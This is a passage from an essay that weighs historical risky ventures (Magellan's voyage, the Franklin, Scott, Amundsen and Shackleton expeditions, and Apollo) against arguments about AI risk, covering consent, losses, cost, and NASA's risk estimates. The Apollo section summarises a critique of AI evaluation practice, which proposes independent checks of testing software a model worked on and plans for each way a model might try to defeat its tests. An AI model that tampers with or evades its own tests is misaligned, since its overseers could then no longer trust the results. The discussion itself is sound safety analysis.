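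Such losses were not unusual for a voyage of this length. By the usual figures, about 170 men left on Vasco da Gama's first voyage to India, from 1497 to 1499, and some 55 returned, so roughly two in three died. Spain's next fleet to the Moluccas, under García Jofre de Loaísa, seems to have done even worse. It left in 1525 with seven ships and 475 men, and according to Sardone (2019), in *El Maluco. La financiación de las expediciones, 1518-1529*, 105 of them reached the islands. Not all of the other 370 died, since some were on ships that had turned back or lost the fleet. Da Gama's losses were public knowledge, so anyone signing on in 1519 had some reason to think he might well not return.

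### What the sailors agreed to

Experienced sailors did not want to go, and Fernández Morente describes months of trouble filling the ships. The royal pilots made excuses until April 1519, when King Charles ordered his officials to enlist them regardless. Criers called for men in the squares and markets of Seville and along the river. When too few came forward, recruiters went to Málaga, Cádiz and the ports around Huelva with money for advance wages. Sailors complained that the pay was poor for such a long and uncertain voyage. An ordinary seaman got 1,200 maravedís a month, with four months' pay in advance, and a share of any cloves.

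Magellan then turned to the foreigners looking for work in Seville, and about a third of the final crew came from outside Spain. Some of the crew were keen to go. Five Portuguese men pretended to be Castilian to get round the king's limit on their number. Pigafetta joined to make a name for himself, and Elcano wanted a royal pardon for an earlier offence.

Most of these men could have refused to go, and the recruiters' difficulties show that many others did. Seven recruits took their first pay and never boarded. But the pilots went under orders, at least two of the crew were slaves, and some of the pages were children. Juan de Zubileta, the youngest to come home, was 16 at the end of the voyage.

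The crew's consent was also poorly informed. Magellan kept the route secret until the ships were at sea, according to Origins' *Magellan's Circumnavigation of the Earth*. The Crown had agreed to stock the fleet for two years, but the *Victoria* was away for three. Sailors knew that long voyages killed people, but they could not have known how large the risk was on this one, because Magellan himself did not know how dangerous the Pacific was.

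Once at sea, a man could leave only by mutiny or desertion. Two who swam ashore at Timor lost all their pay, as did two who left at Brunei. The *San Antonio*'s mutineers faced no charges after a six-month inquiry in Spain. The Crown later gave Gómez, who had abandoned the fleet at the strait, a coat of arms that credited him with guiding it there.

The best evidence of the crew's willingness is that some of them sailed again. About six weeks after getting back, Elcano volunteered for another voyage to the Moluccas. He sailed with Loaísa and died in the Pacific in 1526 (Mazón Serrano 2026, *500 años de la muerte de Elcano*). Six other veterans of Magellan's fleet went with him, and several more joined later expeditions. Their consent was about as informed as it could be, because they knew what such a voyage was like. But they were a small minority of those who had sailed in 1519, and the men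 who had suffered most had died before they could make the same choice.

### What the voyage earned

According to Inquirer's *Magellan’s grocery list*, the fleet cost about 8.75 million maravedís and the *Victoria*'s cloves sold for about 7.9 million. The backers therefore lost money on the cloves alone, but the article reaches a profit by adding the rest of the cargo. Turner (2009) also finds a modest net profit, even after the lost ships, wages and pensions, but calls it a disappointment for the investors. Sardone, however, notes that the Crown shared the proceeds with the crew. Whether the backers lost money overall depends on what else is counted, such as the *San Antonio*, which returned intact, and back wages that the Crown owed but often did not pay. They probably came close to breaking even. This was a remarkable result for an expedition that lost three of its five ships, and it was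 possible because cloves could sell in Spain for up to 70 times their price in the Moluccas.

The king ordered his officials to hand all the cloves to Cristóbal de Haro, a merchant from Burgos who had put up perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the money for the fleet. Haro also took over settling the crew's wages.

A few of the crew did well. Elcano's pay and cloves came to 613,251 maravedís, and the king granted him a pension of 500 gold ducats a year. An ordinary seaman on the *Victoria* earned about 84,000 maravedís, nearly six years' wages for three years' work. But only 41 people had a share in the cloves, and some of them had died, so their families collected the money. Officials worked out the wages due to 187 men, but the records show payments to only 92 of them or their heirs, 77 of them in full.

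Many of the families spent years asking for the rest. Juana Durango, the widow of one of the captains, petitioned from 1526 to 1534 and said she and her daughters were living on charity. The court never settled her claim because nobody could establish whether her husband was dead. The heirs of one ship's boy were still suing in 1552.

The Crown's largest return was political and came in 1529, when Portugal paid Charles 350,000 ducats to give up his claim to the Moluccas. That was about 131 million maravedís, or fifteen times the cost of Magellan's fleet, though Charles had also paid for other expeditions in the meantime. His claim rested on a report from Elcano and his officers that the islands lay on Spain's side of the line dividing the two empires, but they were on Portugal's side.

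The gains in knowledge spread further and lasted longer. The voyage showed how wide the Pacific was and that ships could sail from one ocean to the other. At Cape Verde, the crew also found that their careful logs were a day behind the local calendar, as happens to anyone who travels west around the world. American Heritage considers the information brought home more valuable than the cloves, and says the expedition discovered the winds that governed sailing in the South Pacific. The strait never became a regular trade route. Spain's Ministerio de Cultura calls the discoveries largely intangible and says the commercial results were less obvious than da Gama's.

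### How far the harm could spread

The people the expedition met had no say in it. On Guam, after islanders took a ship's boat, Magellan's men burned forty or fifty houses and killed seven people. They burned more houses on Mactan and later robbed ships on the way to the Moluccas. This was a lot of violence for a crew of that size, but it ended when the ships left.

The Philippines did not suffer an epidemic on the American scale after contact. Cebu already traded with Chinese and Arab merchants, so its people had probably been exposed to most of the diseases that Europeans carried. Guam was more isolated, and after Spain colonised it in the following century, war and disease killed most of its people. If Columbus's voyage was partly responsible for what followed, so was Magellan's, though less directly and on a far smaller scale.

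If all five ships had sunk, about 250 families would have lost someone, the king and Haro would have lost their money, and Europe would have carried on as before. The possible harm was clearly bounded, and critics of the AI analogy are right that the danger fell mainly on those aboard. Defenders can fairly say that people accepted terrible odds for a large and uncertain gain. But they can't cite the voyage as a model of free and informed choice, and the men who took most of the risk got little of the reward.

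Loaísa's expedition later came close to that worst case. According to Armada, one of its main purposes was to rescue the *Trinidad*'s survivors. Only two of its seven ships reached the Moluccas region, and only a few of the men who got there returned to Spain. Spain was still able to send ships into the Pacific after the disaster, and Andrés de Urdaneta, one of the few who returned, later took part in the expeditions to the Philippines.

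## Polar expeditions: Franklin, Amundsen, Scott and Shackleton

Magellan's recruiters had to search the ports of southern Spain to fill his ships, but when Captain Robert Falcon Scott of the Royal Navy prepared to sail for the South Pole in 1910, about 8,000 people applied for some 65 places. Polar explorers fit the description of volunteers who knowingly risk their own lives much better than the sailors of 1492 or 1519 do, and Antarctica had no inhabitants for them to harm.

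Sir John Franklin took two British naval ships into the Arctic in 1845. Scott raced the Norwegian Roald Amundsen to the South Pole in the southern summer of 1911 to 1912. Sir Ernest Shackleton, who had served under Scott, set out in 1914 to cross Antarctica. His own party sailed in the *Endurance*, and the Ross Sea party landed on the far side of the continent to lay stores for the last part of the crossing.

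| | Franklin, 1845–48 | Amundsen, 1910–12 | Scott, 1910–13 | Shackleton, 1914–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Complete the Northwest Passage | Reach the South Pole first | Reach the Pole first, and do science | Cross Antarctica |
| Men | 129 | 19, with 5 going to the Pole | About 65, with 5 going to the Pole | 56, in two parties of 28 |
| Preparation | Strengthened ships with steam engines, food for three years | Large depots, skis, 52 dogs | Smaller depots, ponies, dogs, motor sledges, men in harness | Strong ship, depots laid from the far side |
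| Deaths | 129 | None | 5 in the polar party, 1 sailor | None from the *Endurance*, 3 in the Ross Sea party |
| Result | Passage not completed | Pole on 14 December 1911 | Pole on 17 January 1912 | Crossing never began |

Most accounts give Scott's losses as five. The extra man is Robert Brissenden, a stoker who drowned in New Zealand in 1912.

### Franklin and the people who went to find him

By the 1840s explorers had traced most of the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. The remaining gap was about 500 km, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Franklin Search*. Franklin left England with 134 officers and men and sent five sick men home from Greenland, which saved their lives. Roberts (2012) calls Franklin's the strongest Arctic expedition yet launched and says the Admiralty was confident it would succeed.

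Both ships became trapped in ice off King William Island in September 1846 and stayed trapped through the next summer. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others were dead. The remaining 105 abandoned the ships and set off for a river on the mainland, but none survived.

Researchers later found high levels of lead in the men's bones, and a popular theory blamed the solder on badly sealed food tins. In *The health of nine Royal Naval Arctic crews, 1848 to 1854*, Millar, Bowman and colleagues (2016) examined surgeons' records from ships that had searched for Franklin with similar food and equipment. They found no clear evidence of lead poisoning. Before Franklin's men left their ships, the ordinary sailors had not died at a significantly higher rate than those on several of the search ships. More of his officers had died (39%, against 6% in the search crews), possibly in accidents while hunting and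 exploring. The comparison is rough, because the surgeons missed many cases of illness and few of the search ships spent as long in the Arctic. But it suggests that Franklin's sailors, who were stranded with no help on the way, were not unusually sick before they started walking.

Rescue could make a big difference to survival, as it did for the crew of HMS *Investigator*, one of the search ships. Nearly three years after entering the Arctic, the ship was stuck too. Its captain, Robert McClure, was about to send his weakest men away on foot, which Millar and colleagues think would have killed them. Then a party from another search ship arrived. Surgeons found just four of the crew in good or fair health, yet only five of the ship's company died.

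The Admiralty had made no arrangements to rescue Franklin, and it sent its first search parties to the Arctic in 1848. In *The Type and Number of Expeditions in the Franklin Search 1847–1859*, the geographer Ross (2002) found 23 different figures for the number of expeditions in the search across 49 publications, ranging from 17 to more than 70. He counts 32 expeditions directly involved, of which 20 searched, 11 carried supplies and one went "to search for the searchers", as Canadian Mysteries' *The Searches for Franklin* puts it.

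Probably about 40 men died searching for Franklin, far fewer than died with him, contrary to a popular claim that the search killed more. A 2016 count on the polar history blog Kabloonas gives 37 deaths, though its itemised losses add up to 36 and leave out some smaller expeditions. They also leave out Joseph-René Bellot, a French officer who volunteered to carry dispatches across the ice in August 1853 and disappeared when it opened around him, as WarSearcher's *A Lonely Cenotaph to Lost Searchers* recounts. An American expedition under Elisha Kent Kane lost another three men.

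Many more of the searchers fell ill. The navy issued lemon juice against scurvy, the disease that had crippled Magellan's crews, but often boiled the juice first, destroying much of its vitamin C. One surgeon recorded no cases in his daily book, then wrote in his general account that few of the men had escaped the disease. He thought few if any would have come home after another winter.

The searchers knew that Franklin had vanished and chose to go anyway, some of them attracted by a £20,000 government reward. But they faced that choice only because of his voyage. When people disappear, others feel bound to look for them, and anyone planning a dangerous voyage can foresee this. The crew's consent therefore doesn't quite cover everyone whom the voyage will endanger. Amundsen himself died on a search in June 1928, when he flew north to help look for the survivors of a crashed airship and none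 of the six people aboard his plane came back.

### The race to the South Pole

Amundsen had told his backers that he was going to the Arctic. Most of his crew believed it too, until the ship stopped at Madeira in September 1910 and he asked each man whether he would go to the South Pole instead. They all agreed, but Amundsen did not give his backers the same choice.

Amundsen spent the autumn before his trek to the South Pole laying depots at 80, 81 and 82 degrees south. Together they held more than three tonnes of supplies, including a lot of seal meat. His men planted lines of flags for miles to either side of the depots, so that a party that had drifted off course would still find them.

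Amundsen's first attempt on the Pole was a mistake. He worried that Scott's motor sledges would beat him, so he set out with seven companions on 8 September 1911, before the winter cold had lifted. The temperature fell below minus 50°C, and he turned back after reaching the first depot. The return was disorderly, and some men got far ahead of others. Hjalmar Johansen, the most experienced traveller among them, brought in a companion with badly frostbitten feet and then criticised Amundsen in front of the others. Amundsen dropped him from the polar party. Johansen killed himself in Norway in 1913, and the expedition's record doesn't include his death.

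The second attempt began on 19 October with five men and 52 dogs. As planned, the men killed many of the dogs along the way to feed themselves and the remaining dogs. They returned to base on 25 January 1912 with 11 dogs.

Amundsen was careful, but he was also lucky. He built his base on the edge of an ice shelf because he thought the ice there rested on solid ground, but it was floating. If the ice had broken away that winter, he might now be the standard example of a reckless explorer.

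Scott divided the hauling among motor sledges, ponies, dogs and men. One of his three motor sledges sank during unloading, and the other two broke down early in the march. The ponies could not stand the spring cold, which delayed his start until 1 November. Scott sent the dogs back at the foot of the glacier that led up to the polar plateau, and from there his men pulled the sledges to the Pole and most of the way home.

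Scott had a smaller margin of safety than Amundsen. He had meant to put his main supply depot at 80 degrees south, but the ponies were failing, so he left it about 57 km further north. The last three men died 18 km short of it, some 40 km after passing the place where Scott had first wanted it. He also added a fifth man to the polar party late, although he had organised the rations for teams of four. On the way back, the men found less paraffin in the depots than they expected because some had leaked past the seals of the tins, whereas Amundsen had soldered his tins shut.

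Edgar Evans, a petty officer, died in February. In mid-March Lawrence Oates, whose feet were too frostbitten for him to keep up, walked out of the tent into a blizzard. Scott, Edward Wilson and Henry Bowers died in the tent around 29 March.

### Why Scott's party died

Scott's last message to the public blamed misfortune, above all the weather, and denied that poor organisation was at fault. The British public largely accepted this explanation for decades. In 1979 the biographer Roland Huntford attacked it, arguing that Scott was a poor leader who had failed to learn what the Norwegians knew about skis and dogs.

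The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon revived the argument that bad weather contributed to the deaths of Scott's party. In 1999 she and the meteorologist Charles Stearns compared the party's temperature readings with about 15 years of data from automatic weather stations near its route. From late February to 19 March 1912, almost every daily minimum the party recorded was 5 to 11°C colder than normal. Only one of the 15 modern years came close. Such cold makes sledges much harder to pull because the runners no longer melt a thin film of water to slide on.

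Sienicki (2010) replied in *The Weather and its Role* by accusing Bowers and Scott of altering their temperature figures to dramatise their situation. He used a neural network to reconstruct the temperatures from other weather records, and concluded that the real minimums were on average about 7°C warmer than the party reported. In *The Never Ending Gale* (2011) he extended the charge to the long storm that, by Scott's account, had trapped the last three men in their tent, and called their deaths "a matter of choice rather than chance". Solomon also doubted that a storm could have lasted so long there, but she did not accuse anyone of inventing the cold.

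Sienicki's correction is about as large as the anomaly Solomon found. Both, in effect, think the recorded temperatures are very unusual for March, but Solomon infers a rare cold spell and Sienicki infers false records. A model fitted to the usual relation between weather stations will tend to predict usual weather, so it is a poor way to rule out a rare event, and the accusation of false records needs better evidence.

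Historians also argue about whether scurvy had weakened the party, and about the orders Scott had left for a dog team to come south and meet him. A team reached the main depot early in March but turned back after waiting about a week.

If Solomon is right that such a March comes roughly once in 15 years, Scott was unlucky, and a plan that failed only in such a year would not have been absurd by the standards of polar travel. But Amundsen had been back at his base for a month when the cold began. Scott's men were still out in March because of his transport and timetable, though the weather may explain why they died then.

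### Shackleton's two parties

Shackleton had already shown that he could give up a goal. In January 1909 he turned round 180 km from the South Pole because he didn't have enough food to get there and back. By turning round he gave up the chance to be the first to reach the Pole, which Amundsen did three years later.

Shackleton had less choice in 1915. The ice caught the *Endurance* before he could land, and by the end of the year it had crushed and sunk the ship, so the crossing was impossible when he abandoned it. He deserves credit for the rescue that followed. He got his men to Elephant Island in three small boats, then took five of them another 800 miles in one boat to reach the whaling stations on South Georgia. His first three attempts to fetch the others failed. The fourth succeeded in August 1916, in a small Chilean naval steamer with no protection against ice, whose crew took a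 considerable risk for people they had never met. All 28 men from the *Endurance* survived.

The Ross Sea party did worse. In May 1915 a gale tore its ship from its moorings and left ten men ashore without much of their food and clothing. They still laid the depots all the way to the foot of the glacier, because they believed Shackleton's party would starve on the march without them, but nobody ever came for the stores. Arnold Spencer-Smith, who had scurvy, died on the way back from the glacier. Aeneas Mackintosh and Victor Hayward later set out across new sea ice and vanished. People who say Shackleton never lost a man overlook these three deaths.

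### What people admired

Oates probably walked out of the tent to give his companions a better chance. The Ross Sea party dragged food across the ice for men they thought depended on it. These acts took courage, endurance and care for other people, and they deserve admiration even if the goal wasn't worth pursuing or the leader took unreasonable risks to reach it.

People admired failed expeditions about as readily as successful ones. Franklin first became famous for an overland journey in northern Canada on which 11 of 19 men died, according to Parks Canada's *Who's who in the Franklin expedition*. The public knew him afterwards as "the man who ate his boots". Ross observes that writers on the Arctic treated nature as an enemy, so an expedition that failed in its purpose could still count as a victory if it got home. Scott became a national hero even though he did not get home. The James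 Caird Society (2012), which commemorates Shackleton, called the *Endurance* expedition his "crowning glory" while admitting that he had not begun the land journey.

Amundsen reached his goal and brought everyone back, but Britain gave him a cooler reception than it gave Scott's memory. He later wrote that the president of the Royal Geographical Society ended a dinner in his honour by proposing three cheers for the dogs. His planning may have counted against him, since a journey that goes well gives the public less suffering to admire. Admiration is therefore poor evidence that a risk was wise. People admired the party that died at least as much as the party that turned back in time.

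Shackleton probably didn't write the newspaper advertisement that has become the most quoted text about his men. It seeks "Men wanted for hazardous journey", offering low wages, bitter cold and a doubtful return, with honour and recognition in the event of success. Enthusiasts have been looking for the original since at least the early 2000s. Smithsonian magazine's *Ernest Shackleton’s Famous Job Ad* reports that nobody has claimed the reward for finding it, now $100 and a case of Madeira. A 1949 book on great advertisements dates it to 1900, when Shackleton had no expedition of his own to recruit for. *Famous Ernest Shackleton advertisement in 1944*, by Garson, identifies a slightly different wording in an earlier book by Carl Hopkins Elmore, but even that book appeared thirty years after the *Endurance* sailed.

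Elon Musk has used Shackleton's advertisement to describe going to Mars. Axios' *Elon Musk* calls it Shackleton's "supposed" advertisement. When an interviewer asked Musk in 2018 whether a Mars colony would be an escape hatch for the rich, he answered that the advertisement for it would be like Shackleton's, with "a good chance of death" (Fortune, 2018). He made the comparison again in April 2021 and called the trip "a glorious adventure", according to *Elon Musk reminds us all*. The comparison is reasonable as a statement about consent, because he was telling possible volunteers that they might die.

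The advertisement also has an AI version. In a blog post about job interviews, the investor Tunguz jokingly imagined what Shackleton might have written in 2025, beginning "Algorithms needed for unpredictable journey". Unlike the original, this version does not address the people who would have to accept the danger.

### Who had agreed to the risk, and who had not

The crews bore nearly all the danger of these expeditions. Most of the men had volunteered, and many knew the risks. Scott, who had already led one Antarctic expedition, wrote in his final message, "We took risks, we knew we took them; things have come out against us". Franklin's sailors probably knew less, since most men on earlier naval voyages in search of the passage had come home, and the Admiralty expected the same of this one. The *Endurance* also carried a young stowaway, whom Shackleton discovered a day out of Buenos Aires,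 according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Shackleton Expedition*.

Franklin's expedition leaves little doubt that the possible harm from a polar expedition was limited, because its worst case happened. Everyone aboard died and Britain lost two ships, but Britain went on exploring the Arctic.

The men's families had not volunteered. The Canadian Encyclopedia says Lady Franklin spent her fortune on the search and helped to equip five ships between 1850 and 1857, before sending out the yacht that brought back a written record of her husband's death. After Scott's death a public fund raised £75,000, but rank affected how much each family received. Scott's family received £18,000, while the widow, children and mother of Edgar Evans received £1,500 between them.

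Unlike Antarctica, the Arctic had people living in it. Several search parties depended on Inuit help, and in 1854 Inuit told the explorer John Rae that a group of white men had starved near the Back River. Rae and his men collected a £10,000 reward for the news. He also passed on reports that the dying sailors had eaten their dead, and Charles Dickens responded by suggesting in print that the Inuit had killed the sailors. Cut marks on the bones have since supported the Inuit account. The Inuit were also right about where the ships had sunk, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition* explains.

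Other polar explorers did Inuit more direct harm. In 1897 the American Robert Peary brought six people from northern Greenland to New York, where four of them died of tuberculosis within about a year. This was a serious wrong, though on a far smaller scale than what happened on Hispaniola.

The weakest part of the case for the polar expeditions seems to be what they gained. Franklin was looking for a route so choked with ice that nobody sailed the whole of it until Amundsen did in 1906. The people who searched for him charted large parts of the Canadian Arctic, and Scott's party hauled back about 16 kg of rocks, including fossils that helped show that Antarctica had once been joined to other continents. These results were real but small beside the benefits people expect from AI. The defenders' argument relies on a large and widely shared gain. The gain here was modest, but it still seems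 right to have let the men go, probably because most of them had agreed to the risk and few other people stood to be hurt.

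## Apollo: the danger to the astronauts

Between 1969 and 1972 the Apollo programme landed twelve Americans on the Moon in six flights, and every astronaut it launched came home alive. The one crew it lost died in January 1967, in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Many people in the programme had expected worse. Magellan's backers could only guess at the danger to his crew. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, tried to calculate the danger to theirs, but the estimated risk was so high that NASA stopped calculating it.

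### What the estimates measured

The surviving estimates differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Chance of landing men on the Moon and returning them safely | A NASA calculation during Apollo |
| 30 astronauts lost before 3 return | Deaths before the first success | The team that first planned Apollo's systems |
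| About 1 in 10 | Chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the 1960s | A study in the news in July 1963 |
| About 75% | Chance that a mission succeeds | Reliability figures for the rocket, capsule and lander |
| 50-50 | Chance of survival or, in another account, of landing | Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins of Apollo 11 |
| As low as 20% | Chance of survival on later flights | An analysis that the astronaut John Young heard about from his wife |
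| 1 in 10 | Chance of losing the crew | A comparison in a 2026 report by NASA's inspector general |

Joseph Shea, later Apollo's programme manager, chaired the team that produced the second figure. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes the figure from a book published in 2000. The team assumed that every part of the system would work at least as well as anything built before. Apollo flew three men at a time, so thirty deaths would mean ten lost crews before one came back, a survival chance of about 1 in 11. This calculation assumes that every failure would kill all three men.

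That assumption matters because a crew can survive a failed mission. If a flight has a 5% chance of complete success, the chance of death could be anything up to 95%, depending on how many of the possible failures the crew can survive. NASA apparently set separate limits for the two risks, 1 in 100 for mission failure and 1 in 1,000 for the death of the crew. A contributor to the online discussion *Apollo 11's chance of failure* cites a 1996 conference paper for those limits and for the chances of success of the rocket (88%), the command module, which was the crew's capsule (90%), and the lander (95%). Multiplied together, these give a 75% chance that all three work. Of the seven attempts to land, only Apollo 13 failed, and its crew survived.

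The same distinction affects the best-known estimate. Jones, citing a 2009 newspaper article, reports that Armstrong and Collins put their chances of survival at 50-50. Another contributor to the online discussion, citing the book *Rocket Men*, says Armstrong's 50% was the chance of a successful landing. If so, Armstrong may have thought a safe return much more likely.

Young's 20% figure is third-hand. The blog post *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* quotes a profile of him in which he recalls that his wife learned of a formal risk analysis while he was training for his 1972 flight. He said that George Low, NASA's deputy director, "never let anybody see those numbers". Young believed that NASA's real reason for cancelling its last three planned landings was fear of losing a crew. His account does not specify whether the 20% applied to each flight or to all the remaining flights together.

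The newest figure is the estimated chance that a mission kills its crew, called the loss-of-crew probability. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports it from a review of the landers for NASA's new Moon programme. The inspector general also noted that NASA could not have rescued a crew stranded at the Moon during Apollo, and still can't.

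Nine Apollo crews flew to the Moon, and all nine returned. If each crew had faced a 1-in-10 chance of death, the probability of all nine returning would have been about 39%. With a 1-in-2 chance of death, it would have been about 1 in 500, and at the planning team's rate, less than one in two billion. The most pessimistic estimates therefore can't be right for the actual flights, though they may have been reasonable for the early designs. But nine safe returns are too few to show whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

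### Why NASA stopped calculating the odds

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that the agency ended numerical risk assessment because it feared the public's reaction. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), Jones says the administrator ended it because he thought the under-5% figure "could do irreparable harm". The head of reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk. Apollo's success seemed to prove him right. Jones traces the space shuttle's dangerous design, and so the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, to the decision to end numerical risk assessment.

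His evidence for the decision is mostly second-hand, and NASA's own guide to risk assessment introduces the story of the early calculation with the words "Legend has it". The outline still seems sound, because Boyer (2018), in a NASA presentation, also says that the agency dropped numerical risk assessment during Apollo and took it up again only after *Challenger*. But Boyer gives a different reason for dropping it, which is that people believed the estimated risk was too high to be true.

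They had grounds for thinking so. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), some of the Apollo calculations greatly overstated the danger because they used cautious figures for each subsystem. The effect of this caution compounds. Suppose a spacecraft has ten essential parts, each 99% reliable, and an analyst enters 95% for each to be safe. The true chance that all ten work is about 90%, but the calculation gives about 60%.

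Both explanations could be true. NASA had good reason to distrust its numbers, but that would have justified looking for better ones. Fear of publicity, a less respectable reason to hide the numbers, probably helps to explain why the agency gave up on them.

NASA still studied the dangers qualitatively. Rice (1975), in *Apollo Experience Report*, says the safety office in Houston wrote a risk assessment for every mission and tracked each hazard until engineers had fixed it or managers had accepted it. Before the first Apollo spacewalk, the office listed ten hazards of the most serious class, including the astronaut becoming detached from the spacecraft. Before Apollo 11, it considered whether lunar dust might catch fire in the cabin's oxygen and whether an astronaut might sink into a deep pit of dust. The assessment for Apollo 16 covered 22 concerns, including the collapse of a parachute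 during the previous crew's descent. NASA traced the collapse to burning fuel and changed several procedures and parts in response.

This method is good at finding fixable faults, but it can't show how much danger is left. A reasonable person might call a hazard improbable whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, but with 22 such hazards, the chance that at least one occurs is about 2% in the first case and about 20% in the second.

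### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were sealed in their capsule on the launch pad, practising the countdown for what would have been the first crewed Apollo flight. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. When a fire started, the three men died before anyone could get them out.

NASA's review board found many kinds of combustible material near possible ignition sources, and concluded that nobody had identified the severe danger of fire. There was little excuse for this, since fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. Shea remembered once saying, with some annoyance, that the spacecraft couldn't catch fire unless there was a spark or the astronauts brought cigarettes aboard. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, admitted that none of them had seriously considered a fire.

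The fire also shows that a risk estimate can be too low as well as too high. Analysts can only include the failures they have thought of, and an estimate for the flight to the Moon doesn't cover a rehearsal on the ground.

Rice partly blames the organisation. The Houston safety office had worked well when everyone knew everyone else, but it did not grow with the programme and no longer saw much of the engineering. After the fire, NASA brought most of the centre's safety staff into one office that reported to its director. Engineers removed much of the flammable material from the capsule, replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture containing nitrogen, and fitted a quick-opening hatch. According to Jones, anyone in the programme could now challenge a design at any time.

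The next crew flew on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. In the meantime, NASA continued work on the rest of the programme and launched its first Saturn V rocket, without a crew, in November 1967.

### Test flights and ways of turning back

NASA approached the landing in stages. Apollo 7 tested the redesigned capsule in Earth orbit, and Apollo 8 orbited the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit. On Apollo 10, two astronauts flew a lander to within about 15 km of the lunar surface and came back up without landing. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

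Each flight also had several points at which the crew and controllers could choose a safer course. After launch they checked the spacecraft in Earth orbit, and they could stay there if anything looked wrong. If they went on, their path could take them around the Moon and back to Earth with only small corrections. Turning back became much harder once the crew fired the main engine to enter lunar orbit, because the engine then had to work again to get them out. The lander's engine could serve as a backup. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon and crippled Apollo 13's main spacecraft, and the crew survived by using the lander as a lifeboat.

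*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), an essay signed "Moonshot Safety", presents this system as a model for AI developers. It lists features they could copy, including criteria that each mission had to meet before the next could fly, testing by people other than the builders, and flight directors with authority to abort at any point. Review boards could also halt progress, and NASA stopped crewed flights after the fire despite the race with the Soviet Union. Moonshot Safety argues that this caution did not slow NASA down and helped it reach the Moon.

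The essay finds little of this at the AI companies and uses Anthropic as its main example. Under time pressure, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software used to test that model. The company had also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before training models that needed the third. It released a model at the third level in May 2025 but had not defined the fourth by April 2026.

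Moonshot Safety proposes that a separate team check any testing software a model has worked on, and that an independent body have the power to stop development. It also proposes giving outside evaluators at least sixty working days with each frontier model, and requiring a plan for each way a model might try to defeat its tests.

### The gamble of Apollo 8

The essay's claim that "no step was skipped" is hard to reconcile with Apollo 8. The mission was supposed to test the lander in Earth orbit in December 1968. By that summer the lander was months late, which threatened President Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management* (Lambright, 1998) describes how Low, who then managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the crew around the Moon without a lander. Christopher Kraft, the head of flight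 operations, wanted them to enter lunar orbit, which would teach NASA more but add to the danger. Intelligence agencies had also warned that the Soviet Union might send men around the Moon by the end of the year.

No crew had yet flown on a Saturn V. On its second test flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook so violently that a crew would have had to abort, if they had survived. To save time, NASA had decided in 1963 to fly the complete rocket at once and skip some of the tests of its parts, an approach it called "all-up" testing. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had thought this extremely risky. Without a lander, the crew of Apollo 8 would also have no spare engine and no lifeboat. If the explosion on Apollo 13 had happened on Apollo 8, the crew would almost certainly have died.

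James Webb, NASA's administrator, was shocked by the plan but let preparations begin on condition that nobody announced it. His successor, Thomas Paine, gave final approval on 11 November, after Apollo 7 went well. He told reporters the next day that Soviet intentions had played no part in the decision. Yet the head of the astronaut office had cited a possible Soviet mission when he asked Borman in August whether he would command the flight. Samuel Phillips, the programme director, declined to give the reporters any odds. In his memo to his superiors, he had written that the crew's lives depended on the main engine firing to bring them home.

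NASA took care over the decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. George Mueller, who ran crewed spaceflight, spent nearly three months raising objections. Frank Borman, the flight's commander, argued for as few lunar orbits as possible and pressed for late improvements to the engine. Apollo 9 later tested the lander before any crew relied on it near the Moon, so NASA had mostly reordered the steps rather than skipped one. Mueller also thought that each extra test flight put a crew in danger. If each flight has a 5% chance of a fatal accident, five flights have about a 23% chance of at least one, so adding a cautious step doesn't always make a programme safer.

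Still, NASA changed the plan because it was behind schedule and feared losing a race, the same pressures that Moonshot Safety says the agency resisted. The essay's contrast with the Soviet Union, which supposedly pressed ahead with its program after failures, is also doubtful. After Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967, the Soviet Union launched no cosmonauts for eighteen months.

Independent tests and the power to stop are sensible ideas whether or not NASA always lived up to them. But Apollo supports only the claim that an organisation in a race can stop after a disaster and can examine a gamble thoroughly before taking it, which is weaker than the essay's claim. The fire killed three people, and NASA could learn from it because everyone else was still able to investigate. AI developers can count on learning the same way only if their first disaster is small enough to leave people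 able to investigate it.

### What Apollo cost and returned

Apollo cost about $22 billion to $25 billion at the time and employed 400,000 people at its peak. The figure of $257 billion in *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* is evidently in recent dollars. In *Bubbles in Society*, Gisler and Sornette (2008) argue that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not have justified such spending. They describe Apollo as a social bubble, similar to a financial bubble, in which politicians, engineers and the public encouraged one another's enthusiasm until they thought mainly about the rewards and lost much of their normal aversion to risk.

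Gisler and Sornette think such bubbles can be useful because people explore things during them that they would otherwise consider too risky. They credit Apollo with many technical innovations and scientific advances, but think the cost was often out of proportion to the return. They allow that later benefits might change that balance.

The astronauts fit only part of this account. Grissom told Webb in 1965 that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life". Astronauts who put their chances at even odds recognised the danger, though they may have overrated the goal. The public was less enthusiastic than the word "bubble" suggests. Polls in 1964 found that between 64% and 69% favoured a landing, but by the summer of 1965 a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, and that share later rose to 40%. Congress began cutting the budget before anyone reached the Moon.

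The theory also rests on a favourable choice of examples. The other cases Sornette had proposed were Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, the Human Genome Project, the cloning of mammals and the technology boom that ended in 2000. All of these left something useful behind, and a fair test would also include cases that did not.

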